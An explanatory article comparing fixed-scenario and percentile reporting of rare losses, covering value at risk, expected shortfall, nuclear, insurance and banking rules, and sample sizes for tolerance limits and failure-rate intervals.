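# Reporting rare failures as percentiles instead of fixed scenarios

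## What does a percentile report say that a few fixed scenarios do not?

Risk assessment means estimating what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would cause. Analysts assess risks for power stations, pension funds, banks and computer systems, and they usually present the results in one of two forms. They may pick a few sets of conditions, such as an ordinary year and a deep recession, and compute the outcome of each. Or they may vary the conditions at random, compute the outcome thousands of times, and report how bad the worst 5%, 1% or 0.1% of the results are.

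A *fixed scenario* is one chosen set of conditions for which the analyst computes the outcome without assigning it a probability. Actuaries and engineers also call this a deterministic calculation. A *run* is one simulated or tested case, such as one simulated year or one attempt at a task by a piece of software. A *Monte Carlo simulation* consists of many runs. In each run, the computer draws the uncertain inputs at random from distributions the analyst has specified, then calculates and stores the result. EBRI, a US research institute on employee benefits, simulates 1,000 retirement paths for each household in its model, varying investment returns, length of life and nursing costs from path to path.

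A *percentile* is the value that a stated share of outcomes does not exceed. If the analyst sorts the losses from 10,000 runs in ascending order, the 99th percentile is at about the 9,900th, with a sampling error that depends on the number of runs. The analyst can also start from a level of loss and find the share of outcomes that are worse, which is the *exceedance probability* of that level. In the notation of *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018), the exceedance probability of a level $x$ is $P(X > x)$, and the percentile at probability $\alpha$ is the smallest $x$ for which $P(X \le x) \ge \alpha$.

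Finance has its own names for these quantities. *Value at risk* is a high percentile of loss over a set period. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, a glossary in the international rules for banks, defines it as the "worst expected loss" at a chosen confidence level. That phrase can mislead a newcomer, because losses beyond the 99% value at risk should occur in about one period in a hundred. *Expected shortfall* is the average of the losses beyond that point. If every loss in the worst 1% of cases doubled, the expected shortfall would double, but the 99% value at risk would not change.

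### A worked example: monthly losses from a computer service

Suppose a company runs a computer service and adds up its losses from outages, wrong outputs and refunds each month. The monthly loss in thousands of dollars is $X = 100\,e^{1.5Z}$, where $Z$ follows the standard normal bell curve. This loss is *lognormal*, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Its median is 100, and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 1.5. That makes the losses very uneven. A month one standard deviation worse than the median ($Z = 1$) costs about four and a half times as much as the median month.

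A planner might choose three scenarios, with losses of 100 in an ordinary month, 500 in a bad month and 2,000 in a severe month. Under the distribution, these sit at about the 50th, 86th and 97.7th percentiles, so about one month in 44 is worse than the severe scenario. If months are independent, the company has a 24% chance of at least one such month in a given year. The average loss in those months is about 4,160, more than double the 2,000 in the plan.

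| Figure | Loss (thousand dollars) | Share of months that are worse |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median, and the "ordinary" scenario | 100 | 50% |
| Mean | 308 | 23% |
| "Bad" scenario | 500 | 14% |
| 90th percentile | 684 | 10% |
| 95th percentile | 1,179 | 5% |
| "Severe" scenario | 2,000 | 2.3% |
| 95% expected shortfall | 2,725 | 1.4% |
| 99th percentile | 3,277 | 1% |
| 99.9th percentile | 10,306 | 0.1% |

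The budget should be based on the mean. Over a long period the service costs 308 a month, or about 3.7 million dollars a year, although more than three months in four cost less than that. A manager who budgeted from a typical month would set aside a third of what is needed. The company should expect losses above the 90th percentile, 684, slightly more than once a year, and should account for them when planning ordinary cash reserves. Months worse than 1,179 come about once in twenty. Months worse than 3,277 come about once in eight years, a reasonable horizon for deciding how much insurance or credit to arrange. The 99.9th percentile corresponds to one month in about 83 years and is useful for considering whether a loss of ten million dollars would close the company.

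Expected shortfall bears on where to spend money on prevention. For a lognormal loss, a formula that Norton and colleagues derive reduces to

$$\text{ES}_\alpha = \text{mean} \times \frac{\Phi(s - z_\alpha)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_\alpha$ is its percentile at $\alpha$. With $s = 1.5$ and $z_{0.95} = 1.645$ this comes to 308 × 0.442 / 0.05, or about 2,725. The 0.442 has a meaning of its own: about 44% of all the money that the service loses over the years goes in the worst 5% of months. A team that halved the cost of every ordinary month and left the worst ones alone would miss nearly half of the problem.

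None of this follows from the three scenarios alone. Their plain average is 867, nearly three times the true mean, because it treats the severe month as if it were as common as the ordinary one. Berkowitz (1999), in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing*, made the same complaint about banks. They computed their stress scenarios outside their main risk models and never assigned them probabilities, so they had no guidance on how much weight to give the results.

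### Putting probabilities on scenarios

The obvious fix is to attach a probability to each scenario. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as the complete set of answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Each answer is a triplet of scenario, probability and damage. To plot the risk, the analyst orders the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The resulting staircase plot shows the probability of reaching each level of damage or worse, and a smooth curve through the steps is the exceedance curve.

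Kaplan and Garrick also pointed out that an entry such as "pipe break" covers a whole category of breaks of different sizes. The service's scenarios can be treated as categories too, with the ordinary one covering all months with losses up to 224, the bad one those from 224 to 1,000, and the severe one everything above (the boundaries lie midway between the scenarios on a logarithmic scale). The probabilities are then about 70%, 23% and 6%, and the weighted average of the three losses is 312, close to the true mean of 308. Three scenarios with sensible weights are therefore enough for a budget, but they still don't describe the tail, because the staircase stops at 2,000 while the curve extends to larger losses.

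This is why Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". Multiplication can equate a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance, and in their view describing risk takes at least a curve, not a single number. The objection also applies to a single percentile. If the 99th percentile is 3,277, the worst case could be slightly larger or a hundred times larger, which is a good reason to report several percentiles and an expected shortfall together.

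Scenarios that nobody has written down are a harder problem. Kaplan and Garrick took up a criticism of the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 US study of nuclear accidents. The criticism was that any list of scenarios is finite, so the reader may worry most about what is missing from it. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence here is that no such accident has happened so far. This can limit how frequent the unlisted accidents are, but it is much less useful for estimating how bad they would be. Simulation has the same problem, because if the loss model for the service contains only outages and refunds, a million runs will not produce a theft of customer data.

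Fixed scenarios can also err on the severe side. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), on the finances of the US public pension and disability scheme, presents low-cost, intermediate and high-cost scenarios alongside 5,000 simulated runs. In the intermediate scenario, the reserves run out in 2034, which is also the median year in the simulation, and 95% of the simulated dates fall between 2032 and 2039. The trustees acknowledge that the low-cost and high-cost scenarios give a range without any probability that the future will fall inside it. For four of the six summary measures they compare, the simulated 95% range lies within the range of the scenarios. This is because the high-cost scenario combines assumptions that all raise costs, whereas in a simulated run high costs from one source are often offset by low costs from another. A planner who combines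 bad assumptions can easily arrive at an outcome far rarer than intended, and cannot tell how rare it is without probabilities.

The same report warns that a chart line marked "97.5th percentile" joins the 97.5th percentiles of separate years, and no single run follows it. The run closest to the line in one year may be far from it in another. Adding the percentiles of separate periods therefore doesn't generally give the same percentile of the total. Twelve months at the service's 99th percentile would cost 39,324 in total, but if months are independent, fewer than one year in a thousand would cost that much, because a terrible month usually falls among ordinary ones.

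### Chance and ignorance

All the figures in the table assume that the analyst knows the distribution. In practice, the analyst would estimate the 1.5 from perhaps two or three years of accounts, which adds uncertainty about the distribution itself to the variation from month to month. Engineers call the variation *aleatory* and the gap in knowledge *epistemic*. PNNL, a US national laboratory, describes aleatory uncertainty as random variability that no one can reduce and epistemic uncertainty as the analyst's state of knowledge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes much the same distinction, between the randomness of the events in a model and uncertainty about how to formulate the model.

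The distinction makes a large difference in the tail. Suppose the accounts are equally consistent with a log standard deviation of 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8. The median loss is 100 in all three cases, so ordinary months would do little to show which is right. The 99th percentile is 1,631 in the mildest case and 6,585 in the worst. Losses would exceed the "severe" scenario in about one month in 160 in the mildest case and one in 21 in the worst. More months of accounts would narrow this gap, but more runs of the simulation would not.

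Kaplan and Garrick distinguished *frequency*, which is how often something would happen over many repetitions and could in principle be measured, from *probability*, which is a degree of confidence, including confidence about what the frequency is. Their full definition of risk is therefore a family of exceedance curves, one for each level of confidence. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) called this "probability of frequency" and considered it the most useful format available. An analyst can also average the curves into one. Weighting the three cases equally puts the service's 99th percentile at about 3,840. That figure is fair for someone who must decide today, but a reader who sees only 3,840 cannot tell that the true value may well be 1,631 or 6,585, or that it might be worth waiting for another year of records.

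Since 2021, the Social Security simulation has included both random year-to-year variation and uncertainty about the long-run averages of the key variables. Each run uses its own set of averages because nobody knows the true ones exactly. The trustees still caution that the true range may be wider than the one they show, because the historical record behind the model may not reflect future shifts.

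*The Case for Monte Carlo Simulations* (Hughes, 2021) gives an example from banking. Some years earlier, Hughes had seen 10,000 simulated paths for the US economy in which the highest unemployment rate was around 15%. The modellers had dismissed the 25% rate of the Great Depression as no longer plausible, but US unemployment then reached roughly 15% in the pandemic. Hughes favours simulation, but he concludes that the 90th and perhaps the 99th percentile deserve reasonable confidence and that the 99.99th is shaky. By that reasoning, the service's figure of 10,306 deserves much more suspicion than its figure of 684.

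Moderate percentiles can also be checked against later results. If 1,179 is the 95th percentile, about six months in ten years should be worse, and twenty such months would show that the model is wrong. Hughes notes that stress scenarios can't be checked this way because they never come true exactly as written, so even in hindsight nobody can tell which team's forecasts were good.

### The causal story in a fixed scenario

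A manager who learns that the 99th percentile is 3,277 still does not know what would have gone wrong in such a month. In a fixed scenario for the same company, the main database fails on the last day of the month, the backup turns out to be two days old, staff re-enter the missing orders by hand, and the company refunds its largest customers, at a total cost of 2,000. An engineer can check each step right away, starting with the age of the backup, and can interrupt the sequence by changing the backup schedule. An analyst may be able to do something similar with a detailed simulation by examining what happened in the runs near the 99th percentile, but not with the lognormal model of the service, which does not represent the events that lead to the costs.

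Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, found the same division in the briefings Federal Reserve staff prepare for interest-rate meetings. The scenarios describe how a financial recession might unfold but not how likely it is, while the probability distributions can show a sharp rise in the risk of low growth without explaining why. Hughes came to value scenarios mainly as a common language in which people without technical training can discuss losses with those who build the models.

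Another reason some central banks have recently moved towards scenarios is that they doubt the probabilities. In April 2025, as Adrian and colleagues recount, the Bank of Canada replaced its usual central forecast with two scenarios and declined to say which was more likely, because it thought uncertainty over US trade policy would make any central forecast falsely precise. Since a scenario only has to describe a chain of events that could happen, the bank could still work out what it would do in each case without having to defend a probability distribution, as it would to report a percentile.

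## How do nuclear safety, insurance and banking report rare losses?

US nuclear regulators started in much the same position as the Bank of Canada in 2025. They could work out what a broken pipe would do to a reactor, but in the early 1970s too few reactors had run long enough to show how often large pipes break. So they specified a fixed accident scenario and left out its probability. Life insurers had generations of death records and banks had daily market prices, so they could more easily defend a probability distribution. The rules in all three fields now use percentiles, although many of those percentiles apply only within a fixed scenario.

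### Pipe breaks and fuel temperatures

The US rule on emergency cooling is an example of what the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls deterministic regulation. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps must replace it before the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, overheats.

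The eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (July 2026 wording) requires owners to calculate the effects of pipe breaks of many sizes and locations, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling system. The calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Other limits cover cladding oxidation and the hydrogen it produces. The calculation does not include the probability of the break.

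At first, owners had to use pessimistic assumptions listed in an appendix to the rule. One of them, still in the eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, is that the reactor has been running continuously at no less than 1.02 times its licensed power. Assumptions like this give a temperature that a real accident probably wouldn't reach, but they don't show how large the margin is. Later experiments showed it was very large. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledged in *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) that the appendix had restricted how some plants could operate and had led engineers to run analyses whose assumptions they knew to be physically wrong.

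Meanwhile, other analysts had started to estimate probabilities. The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) of 1975 examined two US plants. Its analysts started with an event such as a pipe break or a loss of power, then traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They estimated how likely each failure was, multiplied the probabilities along each path, and plotted deaths and property damage as exceedance curves. They found that small leaks and operator errors mattered more than a rupture of the largest pipe. In 1979, a valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and released coolant much as a small break would, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling.

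By 1990, reviewers had concluded that the 1975 study understated its uncertainty. That year the NRC published its next large study, NUREG-1150, which covered five plants and sampled the uncertain inputs many times. For each plant it gave the 5th percentile, median, mean and 95th percentile of the yearly frequency of core damage. This is the "probability of frequency" format that Kaplan recommended.

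Since 1988, the cooling rule has let owners use a realistic model in place of the pessimistic one, as long as they estimate its uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the limits hold. In its 1989 guide, the NRC accepted a probability of 95%, mainly because engineers already used that figure for similar calculations. Owners identify the uncertain quantities, such as the reactor's initial power, the heat conductivity of the fuel and the performance of the pumps. They also check the computer model against experiments and calculate the resulting spread of peak temperatures.

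If those temperatures follow a bell curve, the guide allows the owner to add two standard deviations to the mean. With an invented mean of 1,700 °F and standard deviation of 200 °F, this gives 2,100 °F. That is 71 °F above the 95th percentile of 2,029 °F, to allow for not knowing the true distribution. *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2013) describes and criticises a later practice that requires 95% confidence as well as 95% probability, and takes at least 59 runs of the model.

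Owners normally have to calculate the 95th percentile of temperature only for the worst break, so the figure assumes that this break has happened. If such a break occurred once in 100,000 reactor-years (an invented figure), a 5% chance of exceeding the limit would amount to one case in two million reactor-years. The percentile also leaves out much of what makes small breaks dangerous. The NRC noted in the same guide that, for small breaks, whether operators recognise the accident and equipment is available matters far more than uncertainty in the temperature calculation.

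Both methods were still in the federal regulations in the summer of 2026, but the choice of accidents may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC published *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule that would define "design basis events", the accidents a plant's safety equipment must be able to handle. Draft guidance would sort accidents into this class or a "beyond design basis" class, mostly by how often the event that starts them occurs. Applicants could treat the rarer class less conservatively and drop some events as not credible.

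Some developers of advanced reactors already sort whole accident sequences by frequency and treat those expected between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years as design basis events. The NRC chose to use the frequency of the initiating event because calculating frequencies for whole sequences would usually take a full risk assessment, which its older licensing rules do not require. The choice affects which accidents are included, because a loss of outside power may be fairly common even though a loss of outside power followed by the failure of every backup generator is very rare.

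The proposal still appears to be pending. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes a different rule, completed in October 2026, as the first major reactor change finalised under the presidential order behind both the rule and the proposal. In March, Marshall and Camacho (2026) reported the final version of Part 53, a separate licensing path for advanced reactors, in *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*.

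### Insuring against one year in two hundred

Solvency II, the European Union's insurance regime, requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. It sets required capital at the 99.5% value at risk over one year, and an amending directive that applies from January 2027 leaves that figure unchanged. Wylde and Failor (2016), in *Stochastic Modeling is on the Rise*, describe it as capital for all but a one-in-200-year scenario, but they caution against imagining a single event. In a simulation, several moderate misfortunes at once may produce a year that bad.

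An insurer with its supervisor's permission can estimate this percentile by simulation. Most use a standard formula made of fixed shocks, each meant to represent a one-in-200-year loss from one source. For shares listed in developed countries, the basic shock is a 39% fall in price, which supervisors adjust for recent market movements. The insurer calculates what each shock would cost and combines the costs using set correlations. If market losses and life-insurance losses are 100 each and their correlation is 0.25, the combined requirement is

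$$\sqrt{100^2 + 100^2 + 2 \times 0.25 \times 100 \times 100} \approx 158.$$

The insurer only has to recalculate its balance sheet a few times, because the regulator has already assigned probabilities to the shocks. But the regulator's shocks and correlations may suit the insurer's business poorly.

Wylde and Failor describe a full simulation, using 30 years of claims on a large portfolio of term life insurance. Each run draws a basic death rate, a rate of improvement in death rates, and any extra deaths from pandemics, earthquakes and terrorist attacks. For each policyholder in turn, the program then uses random numbers to determine whether they die, give up the policy or continue into the next year.

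The basic death rate varies between runs because the insurer does not know it exactly. Wylde and Failor take its relative uncertainty to be about one divided by the square root of the number of past claims, which is 20% for an insurer with 25 claims and just under 3% for one with 1,250. They use fixed rates for policyholders giving up their policies because they could not find a convincing distribution for these.

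In 10,000 runs, the 90% value at risk of the death benefits, in today's money, was about $357 million. The average of the worst 10% of runs, or expected shortfall, was $368 million, 3% higher. In the computer-service example, the 95% expected shortfall was 2.3 times the 95th percentile. Expected shortfall adds much less information for a large portfolio of separate lives because its tail is much thinner than that of a business in which a single bad month can cost thirty times the usual amount.

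US life insurers have to make both kinds of calculation. Under VM-20, the rule for reserves against future life-insurance claims, they calculate a formula-based reserve, a deterministic reserve and a stochastic reserve, and broadly hold the largest of the three. The deterministic reserve uses one prescribed path for interest rates and share prices, with cautious assumptions about other risks. For the stochastic reserve, the insurer calculates the assets it would need on each of many economic paths and averages the worst 30%. A 2011 draft of *VM-20* already had this structure, along with tests that let insurers skip the heavier calculations for products with little exposure to the relevant risks.

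Thirty percent is a large share to call a tail, but a reserve is meant to pay claims in ordinary and moderately bad conditions. Separate capital covers rarer losses, so the two calculations need not use the same percentile. Wylde and Failor also point out that VM-20 requires random variation in economic conditions but leaves random variation in deaths optional, so two insurers' averages over the worst 30% can measure somewhat different things.

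The rule is still changing. Amendments to the 2027 manual of the association of US state insurance regulators (NAIC, 2026) allow insurers to count an "aggregation benefit" in the stochastic reserve. This is the reduction in the reserve an insurer gets by calculating blocks of policies together, when the paths that are bad for one block are better for another. NAIC's life insurance committee reported in August 2026 that the amendments had been adopted.

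Storms and earthquakes need a different kind of model, because an insurer may have seen only one or two great hurricanes. A catastrophe model generates many thousands of artificial years of storms, estimates the damage to each insured building, and sorts the years by loss. Insurers usually draw two exceedance curves, one for the largest single event in a year and one for the year's total. A year with storms costing 60 and 50 counts as 60 on the first curve and 110 on the second, so readers need to know which curve a figure comes from.

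Lloyd's of London is an insurance market made up of dozens of separately run syndicates. It uses these curves but also requires each syndicate to estimate what it would pay in fixed "realistic disaster scenarios", such as a major hurricane striking Florida or a large earthquake in California.

### The trouble with value at risk

Since the 1990s, banks with approved models had calculated the capital for their trading from the 99% value at risk over ten days. Two well-known problems led to a change. The first, described above, is that value at risk does not change when the losses beyond it grow. A trader can exploit this by selling protection against an event with a 0.9% chance of costing 100. The trade's 99% value at risk is zero, and would still be zero if the payout were 100 million. Its 97.5% expected shortfall is 36, because this is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of cases, which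 include the 0.9% that cost 100. Expected shortfall also grows with the payout.

A second, less obvious problem is that value at risk can make spreading money over two borrowers seem to create a risk that neither loan had. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of defaulting and losing 100. Each loan loses nothing in 96% of cases, so its 95% value at risk is zero. Held together, the loans have a 7.84% chance of at least one default, so their combined 95% value at risk is 100.

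Expected shortfall gives more sensible results for the loans. For a single loan, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% that lose 100 and another 1% that lose nothing, so the average loss is 80. When losses come in lumps like this, the average has to cover exactly 5% of the probability, even if that includes some cases equal to the value at risk. For the pair, 0.16% of cases lose 200 and another 4.84% lose 100, so the average loss is 103.2.

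| Holding | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|
| One loan of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent loans of 100 | 100 | 103.2 |
| One loan of 200 | 0 | 160 |

A bank would therefore get a lower value at risk by lending the whole 200 to one borrower, but a lower expected shortfall by splitting it. In 1999 Philippe Artzner and three co-authors proposed that any sound measure of risk should be *subadditive*, meaning that the figure for a combined portfolio is never more than the sum of the separate figures. Expected shortfall always meets this condition, but value at risk sometimes does not.

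Defenders of value at risk can reply that the example depends on the numbers. At the 99% level, each loan has a value at risk of 100 and the pair also has 100, so pooling reduces the total from 200 to 100. For losses that follow bell curves, value at risk is subadditive at every level banks use. The problem is most serious when a portfolio contains large losses whose individual probabilities are just below the chosen tail probability. A bank that knows the rule can look for such losses.

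The global standard now uses expected shortfall for most trading risks. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* (January 2023 version) requires banks to calculate the 97.5% expected shortfall every day. For a bell curve, this is almost the same as the old measure, at 2.34 standard deviations above the mean compared with 2.33. For the computer service's lognormal losses, it is 3,977 compared with 3,277, about 21% higher. The change therefore increases capital most for losses with the heaviest tails.

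Banks also have to calibrate the figure to a period of stress. Using records that go back to at least 2007, they find the 12 months in which their current holdings would have lost most, and calculate expected shortfall from the market movements of that period. Some newer products have no prices going back that far, so the bank uses a smaller set of market variables and scales up the result. If the smaller set gives 50 in the stressed year and 20 today, and the full set gives 24 today, the result is 50 × 24/20, or 60. Much as in the nuclear calculation, the 97.5% applies within a bad year that the bank has already selected, and does not account for how likely such a year is.

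The standard allows only part of the benefit of pooling risks. Banks calculate expected shortfall for all their trading together, and again separately for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. They then average the combined figure and the sum of the separate ones. If the combined figure is 70 and the sum is 100, the charge is based on 85. This guards against correlations that look low in the data but rise in a crisis.

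The Basel Committee made an exception for loan and bond defaults in the trading book, where it kept value at risk, at 99.9% over one year. The pooling problem remains at that level. The lowest default probability a bank may assume is 0.03% a year. One bond of 400 with that probability has a 99.9% value at risk of zero. Four independent bonds of 100, each with the same probability, have about a 0.12% chance of at least one default, so their value at risk is 100. Real trading books contain many more bonds, and the rules require banks to account for concentration, so the effect will usually be smaller.

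National regulators decide when the standard takes effect, and several have been slow. In 2025 the European Union postponed its version of the market-risk rules to January 2027. The UK's bank regulator, the PRA, proposed adopting the expected-shortfall model and later proposed delaying it until January 2028. US regulators published a proposal in July 2023 and still had not finalized it two years later. A bank may therefore report the old percentile or the new average, depending on where it is based.

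### What expected shortfall costs

Expected shortfall is an average over the tail, so it depends on a few very large losses. With 10,000 runs of the computer-service model, the estimate of the 97.5th percentile would typically be off by about 4%, and the estimate of the expected shortfall beyond it by about 7%. A year has only about 250 trading days, so about six lie beyond the 97.5th percentile, and one very large loss can account for much of their average.

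Expected shortfall is also harder to check against later results than value at risk. Supervisors can backtest value at risk by counting the days with larger losses, but for expected shortfall they have to judge whether the losses on those few days were the right size on average. Any percentile, including value at risk, also has a scoring rule that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports it honestly. Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no such rule exists for expected shortfall by itself. Later work found one that scores value at risk and expected shortfall fairly together.

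Under the Basel rules, banks calculate capital from expected shortfall, but supervisors test the models by counting the days when losses exceed value at risk. A trading desk loses permission to use its model if losses exceed the 99% figure on more than 12 days in a year, or the 97.5% figure on more than 30. A good model would average about two or three days a year beyond the 99% figure and six beyond the 97.5% figure. These tests can catch a model that puts the percentile in the wrong place, but a model that gets the percentile right and badly underestimates the losses beyond it could pass them for years.

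### Why fixed scenarios remain

The US Federal Reserve still builds its main test of large banks around one severe recession. In the 2025 version, unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall by a third. The Federal Reserve estimates how far each bank's capital would fall and uses the result to set part of the bank's capital requirement for normal times. In October 2025 it proposed publishing its models and scenarios for public comment, but the test would still use fixed scenarios.

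Hughes (2020), in *Scenario Analysis in the Age of COVID-19*, traces the use of fixed scenarios in bank stress tests to early 2009, when markets doubted whether large US banks were solvent. Using two simple scenarios, the banks produced results in a few weeks. Preparing models for a simulation would have taken much longer, and frightened investors would have found the results harder to follow. Hughes would add simulations to the tests today. He argues that the loss figures look more exact than they are, since each is the midpoint of an error band that widens as the scenario gets stranger. He also expects a tenth scenario to add little to the first nine, which is a fair reason to doubt that more scenarios alone would fix the problem.

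Supervisors also give every firm the same scenario so that the losses can be added together. If each syndicate at Lloyd's estimates its loss from the same Florida hurricane, Lloyd's can add the estimates to find what the whole market would pay. A banking supervisor can do the same for banks' losses in one recession. Firms' separate 99.5th percentiles can't be added this way, and neither can the percentiles of separate months. Firms with different simulation models may also disagree about how rare a loss is, and a shared scenario removes that disagreement from the comparison.

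Nuclear engineers need definite accidents to design against. The design-basis accidents determine, for example, the flow and pressure a pump has to deliver, and which equipment needs the strictest quality control. Probabilistic studies and operating experience have also added required cases. The NRC cites a complete loss of alternating-current power and a failure of the reactor to shut down when it should. Neither was in the original set, and plants now have to show that they can cope with both. The agency's 2026 proposal would also keep the calculations that assume a large release of radioactive material from the fuel, whatever the cause.

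Fixed calculations can also reveal errors in a simulation. Wylde and Failor compare the average of their runs with the result from a single set of best-estimate assumptions, and treat a difference as a possible sign of a mistake. This check can catch a programming error or a wrongly specified input, but a correct average is only weak evidence that the tail is correct.

Sometimes there is too little data to estimate a percentile. For market variables that trade too rarely, the Basel Committee requires a stress scenario at least as cautious as the 97.5% expected shortfall. If the bank cannot produce one that its supervisor accepts, it must use the largest loss possible. For default risk, a yearly loss beyond the 99.9th percentile should happen about once in a thousand years, so no bank has enough records to show whether its figure is right. The Committee acknowledges this in the standard and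 tells banks to rely more on stress tests and scenarios, including ones worse than anything in the historical record.

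## How many runs does a percentile need?

An engineer with a computer model can run it again, whereas a bank can't collect a thousand years of default losses. But each run takes time and money, so engineers want to know the fewest they need. In the early 1990s GRS, a German nuclear safety institute, adopted a formula that the statistician S. S. Wilks had published in 1941. The formula works for a distribution of any shape, whereas the NRC's rule of adding two standard deviations to the mean assumes a bell curve.

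### The largest of 59 runs

An engineer wants a temperature that at least 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Call the true 95th percentile $Q$. Each run has a 95% chance of landing below $Q$, wherever $Q$ happens to be. If the runs are independent, all $n$ of them land below it with probability $0.95^n$. Otherwise at least one run lands above $Q$, and then the largest result is above $Q$ too. For the percentile at probability $\gamma$, the largest result is therefore high enough with confidence

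$$\beta = 1-\gamma^n.$$

Setting both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to 0.95 gives $n = 58.4$, so the engineer needs 59 runs. The largest of the 59 results is a *tolerance limit*, a value, computed from a sample, that lies above a stated share of all outcomes with a stated confidence. Engineers write this limit as 95/95, with the share first and the confidence second. A 99/95 limit takes 299 runs, and a 99.9/95 limit takes 2,995.

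The formula includes neither the number of uncertain inputs nor the size of the population. Pérot, Le Cocguen and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization*, took advantage of this at Cadarache in France, where 2,714 drums of radioactive waste were giving off hydrogen. Measuring one drum takes more than a month. To find a limit that 90% of the drums would fall below, with 90% confidence, they needed results from only 38.

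With the largest result as the limit, 22 drums would have been enough. Pérot and colleagues used the second-largest, which takes more measurements but gives a steadier figure. The second-largest result is too low if no run lands above $Q$, or if exactly one does, so its confidence is

$$\beta = 1-\gamma^n-n(1-\gamma)\gamma^{n-1}.$$

For a 95/95 limit this requires 93 runs. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, derive the version for any rank. If the engineer sorts the results in ascending order and uses the one in position $s$, the confidence is the probability that fewer than $s$ runs land below $Q$:

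$$\beta=\sum_{j=0}^{s-1}\binom{n}{j}\gamma^j(1-\gamma)^{n-j}.$$

Using the third-largest result as the limit requires 124 runs. The table shows the benefit of the extra runs for the computer service's monthly losses, whose true 95th percentile is 1,179. It gives the limits an analyst would get from many separate batches.

| Result used as the 95/95 limit | Runs per batch | 5% of batches give less than | Median batch | 5% of batches give more than |
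|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest | 59 | 1,190 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| Second-largest | 93 | 1,180 | 2,320 | 5,500 |
| Third-largest | 124 | 1,180 | 2,080 | 4,100 |

All three limits have about the same 5% chance of being too low, but they overshoot by very different amounts. A single extreme month can push the largest result to 11,000, while the third-largest gets that high only if one batch contains three such months. For a plant that runs close to its safety limit, the difference between 3,000 and 2,080 may decide whether it passes.

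The engineer has to choose the rank before seeing the results. A plant that exceeds its limit in exactly 5% of possible runs should fail the test, but it passes a 59-run test just under 5% of the time. If the engineer responds to a single bad result by adding 34 runs and switching to the second-largest value, the plant's chance of passing rises to 7.5%.

### When nothing fails

Many tests produce only passes and failures. If each run fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean batch is

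$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is Wilks' formula solved for the percentile instead of the number of runs. After 100 clean runs the exact upper limit is 2.95%, and after 3,000 it is about one in 1,000. The true probability may be far lower or even zero.

A Bayesian analyst, who starts from a prior belief about $p$, gets nearly the same answer. Pál and Makai show that a prior treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely counts as one extra clean run. This prior is pessimistic for a well-built system because its average failure probability is 50%. A more favourable prior would reduce the number of runs needed, but the analyst would have to justify it.

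A good system can easily fail such a test. Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A system that fails once in 20,000 runs, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing all 30,000 without failing. For a 95% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 585,000 runs. A tester who expects a few failures should therefore plan a larger batch that the system can pass despite them.

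The usual method for a batch with some failures is the 95% *Clopper–Pearson interval* (1934). Its upper end is the failure probability at which a batch would have the observed number of failures or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the probability at which a batch would have that number or more only 2.5% of the time. For two failures in 100 runs, the interval runs from about 0.25% to 7%. For one failure in 10,000, it runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800, which is a reason not to report "one in 10,000" by itself. The $3/n$ rule, which applies to a batch with no failures, puts the whole 5% on the upper side. For the upper end of a two-sided interval, the 3 becomes 3.7.

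People who test AI models often use a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, argue against using this interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. After a batch with no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point, as if the tester were certain of the rate. In 80,000 simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, intervals calculated this way contained the true success rate much less often than they should have.

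Bowyer and colleagues also find Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary, and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation from 1927. However, their simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so few were near the ends, where rare failures lie. After 100 clean runs, the one-sided Wilson limit is about 2.6% instead of 2.95%. If the true failure probability were 2.7%, 6.5% of 100-run batches would be clean, and the Wilson limit from those batches would be too low. Pál and Makai call Clopper–Pearson very conservative, but they accept it where the confidence must never fall below the stated level. A safety regulator may well want that guarantee.

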